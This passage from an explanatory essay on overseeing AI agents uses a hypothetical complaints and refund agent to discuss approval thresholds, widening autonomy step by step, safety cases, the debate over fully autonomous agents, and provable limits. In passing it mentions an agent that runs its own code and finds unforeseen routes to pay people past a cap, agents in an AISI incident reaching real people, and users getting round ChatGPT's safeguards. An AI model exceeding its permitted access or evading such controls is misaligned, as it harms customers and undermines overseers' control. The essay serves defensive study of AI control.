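IMDA also recommends human approval for irreversible actions and for payments above a set amount, but says constant oversight of everything is impractical at scale. If the agent settles 1,000 complaints a day and a clerk needs three minutes to approve each one, approving them all takes 50 hours of work a day. Approving only the riskiest 4% takes two hours. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions are risky, and the letter that reveals the address might look routine. Holding all letters for a few hours would make mistakes easier to stop, but it would also delay replies.

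*Resilience Meets Autonomy* accepts full automation for balancing the load on an electricity grid, where people can't act within milliseconds, provided the system has predefined limits and a safe fallback for when it can't continue normally. It recommends human approval for decisions about restoring service, where an error could cause major harm. It also cites an ISO report on adding non-AI safety functions to AI-controlled equipment.

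Fallbacks depend on conditions that can change. A self-driving car might pull over and wait for instructions. Manheim and Homewood point out that this assumes someone is there to notice a problem, which may no longer be true if the owner starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside. The complaints agent can pass difficult letters to a clerk, but if a storm raises the number from the usual 50 a day to 400, the clerks will fall behind and customers without power will have to wait.

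### Extending autonomy as evidence accumulates

The company can start with tight limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable. Suppose it wants the expected loss from mistaken refunds to stay below €1,000 per 200 refunds. If each refund is capped at €50, the error rate has to be below 10%. The company can show this with 95% confidence by checking about 30 randomly chosen refunds and finding no errors. If the cap is €200, the error rate has to be below 2.5%, and showing that takes about 120 checked refunds without an error.

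Those 120 refunds should include claims for more than €50, since larger claims may involve different kinds of complaint. Clerks could check the agent's proposals for these claims before it has permission to pay them. The company still needs a cap, because 120 refunds are far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out a similar framework for teams that work with AI, with several levels of autonomy and measurable criteria for moving a task between them. Bara warns that as an AI system gets better, checks become harder to justify but more necessary. Checking polished work also takes up the time of the skilled staff whose workload the AI was supposed to reduce. Bara hasn't yet tested the framework in practice. IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, because organisations can't anticipate all the risks.

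### A safety case without an error rate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Manheim and Homewood say that anyone who deploys an AI system should explain why its supervision is sufficient for the risks, rather than just mention that a human is in the loop.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence. It notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. The paper calls for safety cases to include quantitative guarantees based on theory, experiments or both.

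If the company can't cite an error rate for its agent, it has to argue that the harm would be acceptable even if the agent failed often. For refunds, it could claim that it will lose at most €10,000 between reviews, and support this with three further claims:

1. The payment system rejects any refund above €50.
2. It stops after 200 refunds until staff have reviewed them.
3. The agent has no other way to pay anyone.

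The claims about the payment system concern ordinary software with fixed inputs. Testers can try refunds of €50.00 and €50.01, a 201st refund and two requests at the same moment. So the safety case relies on a program they can test thoroughly rather than on a model whose errors they can't predict. The claim that the agent has no other way to pay is harder to support, because testers have to look for routes that nobody intended. STPA can help them find some. The company should also state which changes would invalidate the case, such as a new tool or a higher cap. Manheim and Homewood's template for documenting controls similarly covers when each control works, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

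The harm from a disclosed address has no natural cap, so the company would need other evidence. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If clerks read 90% of letters before they go out, notice 80% of the disclosures in them and stop 95% of those they notice, they prevent about 68% of disclosures. The other 32% reach someone, and that share is an estimate of $P(H\mid F)$. The 80% is the least certain figure, and if the company can't support it with evidence, removing the agent's access to addresses is safer.

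The case can be short when failures do little harm. Manheim and Homewood mention a text adventure game as an arguable example, but warn that developers can too easily assume entertainment is harmless.

### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that some agents are too dangerous to build, even with human supervision. They distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths in the program; at the third, it decides how to use a tool; and at the fourth, it controls a series of steps. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code.

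The complaints agent is at the fourth level. It decides what to do and when, but people decide which functions exist. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can build security measures into the first four levels because they control the code that the agent can use. An agent that runs its own code might create a security breach the developers didn't foresee. In the refund example, such an agent might find another way to pay people that the €10,000 limit doesn't cover.

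Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of products, research and news reports, where they find many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about agents in general.

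Their definition also leaves it unclear which agents they oppose. In the text, a fully autonomous agent runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels includes any agent that creates and runs new code. Under the broader definition, they would oppose even coding agents that work in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agents can't affect other systems. The narrower definition is easier to defend, since the agents in AISI's July incident could reach real people only because they had access to the live internet.

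Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of fully autonomous AI hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argue that even very capable AI should remain under some human control. The two sides disagree partly about whether limits would prevent those benefits, a question the review can't settle.

### The search for provable limits

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove that an AI system will stay within acceptable limits in much more open settings. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

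The refund limit is a simple example. The world model describes payments, the specification allows a loss of up to €10,000 between reviews, and a verifier could check a proof that the payment software enforces this limit. Letters are much harder, because the world model would have to include who might read them and what those readers might do, and somebody would have to define harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should, where possible, overestimate the effects to be safe.

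Any such proof applies only to the world as the world model describes it. If the model leaves out couples who have separated, the company could prove that a letter is safe when it reveals the wife's address. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors in its observations, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and update them as conditions change. This might help with novel situations, but it is still mainly a research vision built on partial results.

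ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, which made training specialised models for the programme less worthwhile.

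In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme has moved £18 million from training models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which filters traffic between computers. That would be valuable, but a firewall handles data in known formats, so its success would be weak evidence that anyone can prove much about replies to letters.

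Ammann expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, while people check the specifications and assumptions. People would still have to think of cases like the separated couple. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can also cover only some parts of a system, which leaves less for people to control. The company could already do this by proving that its payment software works and using other measures for the letters.

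### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

People buy a general system partly because it can do things nobody planned for, and a list of permitted actions may exclude those things. The value lost depends on the work. If 70% of complaints need refunds of €50 or less, and each complaint the agent settles saves €5, an agent limited to €50 refunds saves €35,000 on 10,000 complaints instead of €50,000. Many companies would accept the smaller saving, even after paying for the reviews.

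For some tasks, the company can let the agent act freely inside the system and restrict only what leaves it. A coding agent in a sandbox can try a thousand versions of a program and submit one for testing and review. This preserves much of the agent's value if people can check the result before anyone uses it.

A sandbox doesn't help with tasks such as calming an angry customer or negotiating with a supplier, because each message has an effect as soon as someone reads it. A company can limit the agent to approved phrases, but it then loses most of the benefit of a model that can respond to anything. Letting the agent write freely means accepting a risk that the company can't reliably estimate for unfamiliar conversations.
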